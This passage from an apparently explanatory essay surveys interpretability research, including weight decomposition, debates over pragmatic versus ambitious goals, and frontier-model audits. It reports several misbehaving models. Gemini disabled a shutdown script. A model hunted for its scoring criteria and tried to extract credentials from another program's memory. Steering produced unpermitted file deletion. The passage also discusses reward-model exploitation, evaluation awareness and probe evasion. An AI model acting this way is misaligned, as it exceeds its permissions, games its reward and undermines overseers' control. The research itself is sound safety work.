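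The repeatability results show how large these differences are. For each part in one run, the team found the most similar part in a run with a different random seed, then averaged the similarities.

| Method | Average best similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
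| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because both of their directions have to match. If each direction has a similarity of 0.5, the similarity of the whole subcomponents is 0.25. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the score only to 0.32.

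Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many faithful decompositions and no single correct set of mechanisms. That is plausible, since even W has two equally good splits when half of the inputs lie on the axes and half on the diagonals. But Méloux and colleagues already found many accurate explanations of one small network, and changing the unit of analysis hasn't narrowed the choice to one. The results also don't rule out poor training as the reason the decompositions differ. To defend the view that the different decompositions are all faithful, researchers would need to show that they make the same predictions about new ablations and edits.

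### Attention across several heads

VPD is particularly useful for attention, where researchers have usually treated each head as a unit. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. The test model has six heads in each layer. One in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, so a researcher who studied heads one at a time would probably call it the "previous-token head".

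The decomposition showed that a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent produce this behaviour across several heads, and that the model needs both on nearly every token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had no distinguishable effect.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to boundaries in the text, at distances that vary between heads. Another pair detects phrases such as "it is". Its query subcomponent responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", but usually has little effect on the output unless a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. The detector is crude and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in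 an earlier sentence.

These examples support the claim that weights can be a better unit of analysis than heads. A label such as "responds to verbs like *is*" would have been incomplete, because the subcomponent's role depends on the key subcomponent it is paired with. Bushnaq and colleagues could detect this dependence because the attention score is an exact sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents. They studied only a few behaviours in one layer in this detail.

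The method assumes that networks don't use all of their mechanisms on every input, but the always-active pair shows that it can still find a mechanism the network uses almost constantly. If a network used two mechanisms on exactly the same inputs, however, counting the components needed for each input would give little reason to separate them.

### Explaining a single word

Understanding a whole prediction is much harder. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one of two searches for the subcomponents responsible, the team looked for the smallest set that still predicted "her" when everything else was absent, and found six subcomponents on two paths. One path carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and predicts a pronoun.

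The explanation passes some sensible tests but fails another. The six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also predict it after "The lady lost". But when the optimiser could leave some of the other subcomponents partly in place, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the word on their own, but they can't suppress other predictions the rest of the model might make.

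The team then required the set to survive damaging ablations and found 150 subcomponents. This set was still incomplete, since new ablations reduced the probability to 0.443. For closing an angle bracket, the easy test gave 14 subcomponents and the strict one gave 158. The team traced the main paths but didn't try to fully understand either of the larger sets.

Like Drori's results on weight-sparse models, the small circuits are a reason to be cautious about research that finds circuits by deleting everything else. In the princess example, the six selected subcomponents predicted "her" more confidently than the full model did. Selecting them had apparently supplied some of the answer, as an overly powerful map can in causal abstraction. VPD's auxiliary network could also supply some of the answer. The third criterion is the main safeguard against this, but the decomposition only partly satisfies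 it.

The larger sets may also limit how much people can understand. If a short prediction by a small model involves 150 parts, a better decomposition won't necessarily give an explanation that a person can follow. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate more of this analysis, which would help if the parts combine in understandable ways. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input. But nobody can run a graph by itself to get the model's output, so the graphs aren't yet a full account of the computation.

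### Editing emoticons by hand

Researchers who can explain a mechanism should be able to change it predictably. The team tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would predict "o" after a colon that starts an emoticon. A simple rule for colons wouldn't work because colons have many other uses. In the third layer, they found six subcomponents that respond specifically to the beginnings of emoticons. They replaced the output direction of one with the direction that raises the probability of "o".

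They compared this with two sets of extra LoRA weights, one trained on 10 examples and the other on 947. Both were also trained to avoid changing the model's other predictions. For each method, the team weighed success at producing "o" against two kinds of side effect.

| Side effects measured on | Manual edit against LoRA with 10 examples | Manual edit against LoRA with 947 examples |
|---|---|---|
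| The 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon | LoRA better | LoRA better |
| Text in general | Manual edit better | LoRA better |

The manual edit required no training examples of its own, though it required the whole decomposition. It was also the first simple editing rule the team tried, and they suggest ways to reduce its side effects. However, the team chose emoticons because the model had an unusually clean set of subcomponents for them.

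The test also makes it hard to judge how well the edit would work on all emoticons. The team counted a token as the beginning of an emoticon if the edited subcomponent was important there, and chose LoRA's training examples the same way. If the subcomponent misses some emoticons, the success score won't reflect this. Labeling emoticons independently of the subcomponent would make the test fairer.

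### Old questions in new places

Changing the unit has removed some problems, but other questions about features have returned as questions about mechanisms. The clearest case is how to group subcomponents. A mechanism may need several rank-one subcomponents, perhaps from different layers, so researchers have to decide which ones belong together. VPD uses description length to do this, with a setting, α, that controls how much large components cost. If the network uses two subcomponents equally often, merging them is worthwhile when roughly

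α < c/(1 − c) × ½ log₂ k

where k is the number of components and c is the share of one subcomponent's uses in which the network also needs the other. With 10,000 components, an α of 10 merges pairs that the network uses together more than about 60% of the time. An α of 60 raises the threshold to about 90%. A pair with 75% overlap is therefore one mechanism at the first setting and two at the second.

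This is close to the earlier question of whether two properties that nearly always occur together are one feature or two. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, because the separate subcomponents were usually interpretable and they rarely needed the groups. That was reasonable for their experiments. But anyone who wants to count a network's mechanisms, or treat a two-dimensional object such as the weekday circle as a single unit, will need a reason to prefer one value of α.

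The other criteria leave similar choices open. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much damage from ablations a decomposition should withstand. They suggest basing the answer on the ablations researchers are likely to perform. They also say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component is. If two backup routes can each produce the right output, a decomposition can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded, even though the network normally uses both.

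The developers write that components meeting all of the criteria would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided that we accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. That is the most basic assumption, and no ablation experiment can establish that there is only one true set. Still, researchers can now measure how badly a proposed set fails and compare it with another, which is harder to do when they disagree about what a feature is.

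The method's history doesn't fit neatly into either diagnosis. The third criterion was already in SPD, but the team learned how poorly random masks tested it only when they tried to decompose larger models. That work led to a new idea, choosing ablations adversarially. SPD also sometimes split subcomponents spuriously when the minimality penalty was too strong. This looked like a weakness of the method but was an engineering fault, and it largely went away after the team stopped the masks from becoming negative.

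### Cost and independent tests

VPD still requires a lot of compute and tuning. Judging by its dimensions, the auxiliary network has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. Training ran for 400,000 steps, with about 33,000 tokens in each. Researchers who apply VPD to a new model also usually have to adjust six settings, three of which need extensive tuning. Better engineering may reduce these requirements, but nobody can infer from a 67-million-parameter model how the method would perform on a frontier model.

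*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version of the method that decomposes only what a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power. Researchers could use it to check whether the problem with W occurs in practice. They could decompose one network for two partly overlapping sets of inputs, then compare the components on the inputs the sets share. If the decompositions differed on which ablations were harmless for those shared inputs, the components would reflect the choice of data more than the network's own organisation.

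Other researchers are decomposing weights in different ways. Chrisman and colleagues (2025) proposed local loss landscape decomposition, which searches for directions in weight space that can reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs, without requiring the components to add up to the original weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is aimed at finding circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead treat each weight as a unit so they can study weights outside any known circuit. They point out that starting from a known behaviour can also work well. In dense language models, for example, harmful output depends on a small set of weights that researchers can remove. But this approach doesn't reveal what else a model contains.

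The team that developed VPD also ran the comparisons with transcoders and LoRA, and most of its core members work at the interpretability company Goodfire. The team has released its code and trained decompositions, so other groups can check the results. As with SAE probes, VPD's advantages may shrink against better baselines. A useful replication would tune the transcoders as carefully as VPD and test how well both predict the effects of interventions not used to train either one.

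## Why researchers turned to pragmatic goals, and the replies

Researchers who have spent years on SAEs and competing methods have views about what went wrong, and some have changed what they work on. Those changes are also evidence, because a team that could keep training dictionaries but stops presumably expects little from spending more hours on them.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his group's research as laying foundations, with superposition as the main problem to solve before more exciting work could start. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on this kind of ambitious programme.

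### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team used to aim for complete reverse engineering of neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For each project, it sets a goal, called a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then looks for a proxy task it can try today, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

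Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. A researcher who thinks a single direction controls a model's refusals can predict that removing that direction will make the model answer harmful requests. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour. It considers "this latent has causal effects and seems to represent awareness of being tested" weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often". Researchers can test the claim about blackmail without agreeing on what a feature is.

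The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They ended the project without examining any activations. These simple methods showed that Gemini wasn't trying to preserve itself, but they don't explain how the network weighs one instruction against another.

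Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, after which it looks for a proxy task that could confirm the findings. If there isn't one, it recommends dropping the project or extending the deadline once. A project on why models make things up started this way. The researchers came across latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline questions it could have answered.

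The post describes one exception, a project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic that started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The project went a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction that seemed to represent the assistant's persona. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. The team thinks Lindsey's group can explore for longer because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. That is plausible, but a two-week limit would still make it hard for anyone to work out a new concept.

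### What the team blames

The team is most critical of how it measured its own progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and believes it would have learned much faster from proxy tasks than from scores for reconstruction and sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller but nonzero error meant, or how small it had to be. This is partly a conceptual problem, since the researchers had no account of what the error measured, but their remedy was a better test rather than a better definition.

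In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, gave an example of how easily researchers can mislead themselves. David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model then described taking a train to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced a stored fact. But they could have got the same result by adding a new, very strong association and leaving the old one in place. In later tests, a passing mention of the Eiffel Tower could make the model say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Answers to more questions about how to reach the tower would have fit both explanations, so the researchers needed to ask a different kind of question.

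The Google DeepMind team also thinks complete reverse engineering is very hard. Features may be spread over several layers, SAEs still make substantial errors, and backup pathways make it hard to interpret experiments that remove parts of a network. Models now also use tools and reason over many steps, so there is more to explain. The team doesn't rule out success with more time and investment, and would like some researchers to keep trying.

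In a footnote, the team suggests that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks past successes came from the clear structure. If this is right, a full explanation of a network would be extremely long even with the best possible concepts. More labour could make the explanation more complete, but no person could hold it in mind. This limit on human understanding would remain even if researchers had clear concepts and enough hours.

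The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it prefers work that would be useful in that time. But its argument doesn't depend on short timelines, since the team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

The team's explanation barely mentions undefined concepts. The team even considers it unimportant whether its new work counts as mechanistic interpretability. But its decision to make SAEs a lower priority also counts against the simplest labour view, because it already had skilled people and plenty of computing power. The decision doesn't favour the conceptual view of practical work either, because the team moved those hours to other experiments rather than to conceptual analysis.

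### Sharkey's paradigm in crisis

Six months earlier, Lee Sharkey had put much more of the blame on concepts. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* uses Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Sharkey thinks interpretability has smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within the main one.

| Kuhn's phase | What researchers do | Sharkey's examples |
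|---|---|---|
| Before a paradigm | Work without agreed theories or facts | None, because interpretability inherited a paradigm |
| Normal science | Solve puzzles with shared concepts, while some puzzles resist | The first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, found structure in individual neurons; the second, from 2022, studied directions in activation space |
| Crisis | Question basic assumptions and try new methods | Neurons that respond to unrelated things ended the first wave; the problems with SAEs have troubled the second since 2025 |
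| Paradigm shift | Gradually agree on something that handles the unsolved puzzles better | Superposition and sparse dictionaries, from 2022 |

Sharkey traces the paradigm to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. The idea that a network spreads its representations over many neurons comes from these fields, as do some of the methods. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified what a brain cell does by looking for the stimuli that activate it most, much as researchers now interpret latents. The standards for a good result are also similar. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, AI researchers reported one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

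Besides the missing definition of a feature, Sharkey's list of unsolved puzzles includes splitting, absorption and the uncertain boundaries of multidimensional features. The paradigm also doesn't explain why features are arranged as they are, such as days of the week in a circle, and it's unclear what it means for a representation to extend over several layers or attention heads. Researchers have proposed partial solutions to each puzzle, but Sharkey thinks they don't fit together. He says DeepMind's poor results with SAE probes were the last straw.

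The end of the first wave is the best test of his account, because we know how it turned out. Olah drew attention to neurons with several meanings in 2018, and researchers made little visible progress on them until 2022. Yet neuroscientists had known about such neurons since about 1998 and had used sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, since 1996. Interpretability researchers therefore lacked a concept that already existed in another field. When asked about this in the comments, Sharkey guessed that knowing more neuroscience would have saved them some time, but not a huge amount. Even with the concept, somebody had to show that it applied to artificial networks and make it work on large ones.

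Several commenters disputed the history. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that most of the inherited ideas date from a time when AI, psychology and neuroscience overlapped, and that scientists in nearly every field disable parts of a system to see what happens. Another complained that Sharkey had left out explainable AI, an older field whose researchers had already discussed many of the same failures. Sharkey accepts that his framing is subjective, and that people who treat interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

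Some of the disagreement was about words. In reply to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the commenter TsviBT asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Sharkey isn't satisfied with the current paradigm either, and he doubts the choice of label affects what researchers should do.

Adam Shai's objections were more substantive. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition, and most of it still made sense. He concluded that the new method might not differ much from the old ones. Sharkey replied that he hadn't called the method a new paradigm, though he expects it to reduce confusion about words like "feature".

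Shai also argued that the slow progress of computational neuroscience may not be due only to the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Artificial networks remove that difficulty, but researchers applying the same concepts to them still haven't made much progress. This is one of the better arguments for a conceptual limit, because the ideas are roughly the same while the experiments are far easier. Shai calls it weak evidence. Only a few years have passed, and Sharkey thinks the current ideas are closer to the right ones than Shai does.

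### The case for ambition

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, defended the original goal four days after DeepMind's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. The programmer learns a little from each message but can still get a misleading overall picture. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, the programmer quickly finds assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

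Gao accepts that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, but denies that the lack of one is the bottleneck now. He points out that AI companies have made rapid progress without a good definition of AGI. He proposes two kinds of test. In one, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs well. In the other, they apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and can gradually make them stricter.

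His argument does weaken one claim of the conceptual camp. The thousands of rival explanations of the XOR network are a problem for someone who has already found several that pass every test. If no explanation of a language model comes close to passing, researchers can improve their explanations for a long time before they have to choose between perfect ones. But a score of zero doesn't show them what to change, because the explanations may be unfinished or may be about the wrong parts. Researchers need a weaker test to make progress, and they can only hope that methods that do well on it will eventually pass the strict one.

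Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't include the neuron layers. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and says a person can often understand the result in a day. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. Drori's later work on unfaithful circuits is another reason for caution.

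Gao also thinks the field rewards the wrong work. A researcher who holds a circuit to a stricter standard may produce a paper that looks no more impressive than the last one, so few people bother. A better definition wouldn't necessarily fix this, and neither would more researchers, because they would have the same incentives.

Some readers thought the goal itself was impossible. One argued that a model contains too much detail for a person to understand, and that even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more reliable. Another reader worried that if developers use a pragmatic signal, such as a deception probe, to improve a model, the model may learn to deceive without triggering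 the probe. An explanation of where the deception comes from could let developers correct the cause, and might be harder to evade.

### Breakthroughs without a plan

In the comments on the DeepMind post, a researcher called Richard criticized the demand for a "theory of change", an account of how a project will eventually do good. He argued that nobody can give one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Requiring a payoff within ten years would have made the demand even harder to meet. Richard wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, which he thinks ambitious interpretability was trying to do. He considers pragmatic interpretability closer to engineering.

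Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest practical steps. We also remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and know much less about the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. But Google DeepMind expects researchers to do too much of this work anyway because they enjoy it.

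Richard's examples count more against North Stars than against proxy tasks. Newton may not have known what mechanics was for, but he could compare its predictions with the movements of the planets. The DeepMind team similarly concedes that North Stars matter less to someone who simply wants to understand networks, but says that such a person still needs objective tests.

David Bau, whose group edited a language model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, also defended curiosity at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo used Venetian glass to improve a Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators valued it for spotting distant ships and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered moons of Jupiter.

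A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed decades earlier that the Earth goes around the Sun. The corrected story supports both sides. Craftsmen with practical aims made the lenses, but Jupiter's moons mattered so much because they could help test a theory astronomers already had.

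### Two scoreboards

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh argues that DeepMind's compromise combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Research can succeed by improving our understanding of a model or by improving some measure of its behaviour, and pragmatic interpretability is supposed to do both. But researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work and then beat baselines that ignore the internals. Projects that beat these baselines survive, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh thinks researchers should choose between understanding the model and improving the measure.

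The DeepMind post partly answers this charge. It says baselines are crucial for a new method but matter less if the aim is to understand something. In that case, it's enough to derive a surprising prediction and test it. Managers and reviewers may not respect this distinction. yogesh cites no case of researchers abandoning a promising explanation because a simpler method scored higher, so the trap is a reasonable prediction rather than an observed trend. We could check it by counting how many of the team's later projects explain a mechanism.

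*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, another reply, supports the change of direction but warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

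Researchers can notice this gap only if they have some idea of what deception is apart from the benchmark. The DeepMind team says that researchers must find natural examples they have good reason to regard as deception before testing a lie detector on them, and that it would be reasonable to wait for better examples. Researchers who use proxy tasks may therefore still have to define deception, even though they can avoid defining a feature.

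### From a handful to hundreds

If researcher hours were the only limit, we might expect a growing field to have made its problems noticeably smaller. In his introduction to the 2025 interview on 80,000 Hours, Wiblin estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. In the second part, he put that starting point at four years earlier. Nanda put the current number at a couple of hundred. These figures are impressions, and the total depends on which of the field's several definitions we use.

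Suppose the field grew steadily from 5 people to 200 in five years, which means slightly more than doubling each year. The total number of researcher-years would be

(200 − 5) × 5 / ln(200/5) ≈ 264

and about 141 of them would fall in the final year. More than half of all the work would be too recent for us to judge its results. The whole effort would also amount to less than a year and a half at the current size of the field, which is very little for a new science.

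The growth therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of labour. The remaining problems might need 500 researcher-years or 50,000. To learn what the extra people contributed, we would need to compare the field with a similar one that didn't grow, or one that grew equally fast with clearer concepts. If many of the newcomers trained SAEs because SAEs were popular, the field could also still have been short of people to do other work.

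The closest comparison is neuroscience, a far larger and older field. Sharkey thinks its computational branch hasn't made much progress with the concepts that interpretability inherited, which suggests that hiring alone wouldn't be enough. But neuroscientists can't read every connection in a brain or rerun it with one change, so extra hours may produce less in neuroscience than in interpretability.

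Some researchers say directly that labour is scarce. Nanda told Wiblin that his field is at an enormous disadvantage compared with neuroscience because it is small and new, with a lot still to do. He wants more talented people to join. But he also thinks that mechanistic interpretability attracts too many people relative to other work on AI safety, because its puzzles are appealing and it has good teaching materials. These views are compatible, since the field could use more people even if those people could do more good elsewhere.

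One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* comes closer to treating researcher hours as the constraint, calling a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, even if it looks very limited today. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also presents the goal as achievable and asks whether researchers can reach it before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire sells interpretability and employs Sharkey, so it has reasons to be optimistic. Nobody in these discussions estimates how much faster the field would move with twice as many people.

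### How far to trust the testimony

These are the opinions of a few people who know each other's work well. Sharkey first presented his argument in a talk at Google DeepMind, and the result he calls the last straw came from the team there. That team thanks Bau, Marks and Lindsey for comments on its post, and Gao thanks Nanda and Lindsey for comments on his. These exchanges probably improved the arguments. But when Sharkey and Nanda agree that SAEs have disappointed, they rely partly on the same experiments, so their opinions shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

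Like Sharkey, Gao has his own work to defend, since his main example of progress comes from his team. People who left the field without writing about it aren't represented. One long-standing critic thanked Nanda for explaining his decision, because "Most people pivot quietly."

It's also hard to separate what researchers think is wrong with the field from what they think people should do next. Someone might believe that better concepts are essential but will take 30 years, and work on probes in the meantime. Someone else might think the concepts are fine but that other safety problems are more urgent. Both would seem to have turned to pragmatic goals for the same reason. A survey could separate these views by asking researchers what they would work on if they had no deadline and a thousand extra colleagues. Those who would run more of their current experiments think the field is short of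 labour, while those who would have no use for the colleagues until someone had a better idea think it is held back by its concepts.

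## Results on frontier models without an agreed theory

AI companies already use interpretability to check their most capable models before release, even though researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Their results show how much a team can do with unsettled concepts. Anthropic describes its work in detail in the system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time.

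### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, then picked out latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these latents was unusually active. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. Staff then read the most worrying transcripts.

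In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the computer for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore other restrictions.

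For this kind of monitoring, a latent only needs to be more active in transcripts that are worth reading. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but the transcript shows what the model did, so nobody has to decide whether the latent is a real part of the network. The examples don't show how many problems the latents missed, or whether a language model could have found the problems they caught just by reading the transcripts.

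### When a label doesn't predict the effect

In another episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

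Anthropic found that amplifying the latent and suppressing it both reduced the model's search for credentials, although from the label we might expect amplification to make the model behave worse. With the latent amplified, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. With it suppressed, the model didn't consider looking in the other program's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. This published result for suppression is the opposite of what an overview by Astral Codex Ten reports, which is that blocking features like this one made the model more aggressive.

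In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both a risky action and the fact that it is bad, so that a small increase makes the action more likely and a large one triggers a refusal. As evidence, the researchers note that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But these three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent, an angle of about 83 degrees, so the latent has little in common with any of them.

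The label may still accurately describe when the latent is active without reliably indicating what the latent does, or even whether more of it is better or worse. Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents chosen by topic usually made a model write about that topic, but a warning about danger and a plan to do something dangerous have the same topic.

Emotion directions, which the researchers derived from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, also had unexpected effects. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Researchers therefore have to test such a direction before using it to make a model safer.

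### Turning activations into text

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train one without examples of correct descriptions. The verbalizer receives an activation from one position in a text and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, as in an SAE, but the activation is represented by a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

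Both models start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. The method doesn't require a definition of a feature, because the verbalizer can use any phrase. But its descriptions begin as imitations of Claude's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

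The descriptions have helped to find the cause of at least one fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a user mentioned vodka in an English message. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked. Because the faulty data can be inspected directly, accepting this diagnosis doesn't require trusting the verbalizer.

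### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

The training objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, for example one that carries information in the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

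False statements can produce good reconstructions. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of "Korean history" and 1 unit of "formal prose". The verbalizer writes "formal prose that quotes a Korean king", although the text contains no quotations. The reconstructor returns the right amounts of Korean history and formal prose, plus 0.5 units of "quotation". The squared error is 0.25 and the activation's squared length is 10, so the reconstruction is 97.5% accurate. Deleting the false statement would make the reconstruction much worse, because it is the only part of the description that mentions Korea.

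The researchers found a similar pattern when they deleted statements from real descriptions. Deleting true statements did the most damage, followed by deleting false statements related to the text, then irrelevant ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable than those that appeared once.

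These checks only cover statements about the text, which researchers can read for themselves. Researchers are more interested in what the model is representing internally, for example that it is being tested. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation something the original model never worked out. If an activation shows that the text is about an engineer's affair and a plan to shut down an AI, the verbalizer could guess that this is a safety test even if the original model had not.

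Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they varied things that ought to affect this belief. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often on actual tests than on ordinary coding sessions, and generally less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, but this may show only that the verbalizer can detect a concept they had just inserted.

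On 7 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing but the model never did in at least 5% of transcripts. But in a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the descriptions did. The researchers read only 50 positions from each long response, and even descriptions from positions right next to the model's own remarks about testing often didn't mention it. So the model may be representing a concept even if the descriptions don't mention it.

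The researchers also compared the method with others by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. AI auditors with the new method could discover this without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained some of the relevant knowledge. When the auditors could search the part of the training data that described the errors, a simple search worked well and the verbalizer's descriptions added nothing.

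### Directions for words the model could say

The Jacobian lens avoids training a second model to interpret the first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find a direction in activation space for each word that a model could say. (Strictly, each direction corresponds to a token, which may be only part of a word.) A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one contains the effect of a small change in each activation at layer ℓ on each activation in the final layer:

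Jℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hℓ,t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs in 1,000 texts. Multiplying Jℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per word.

The averaging matters because an activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. Suppose direction A raises the score for "France" by 2 in each of 1,000 texts. Direction B raises it by 10 in 50 of those texts, all about the Eiffel Tower, and has no effect in the rest. Their average effects are 2 and 0.5, so the lens links "France" much more strongly to A.

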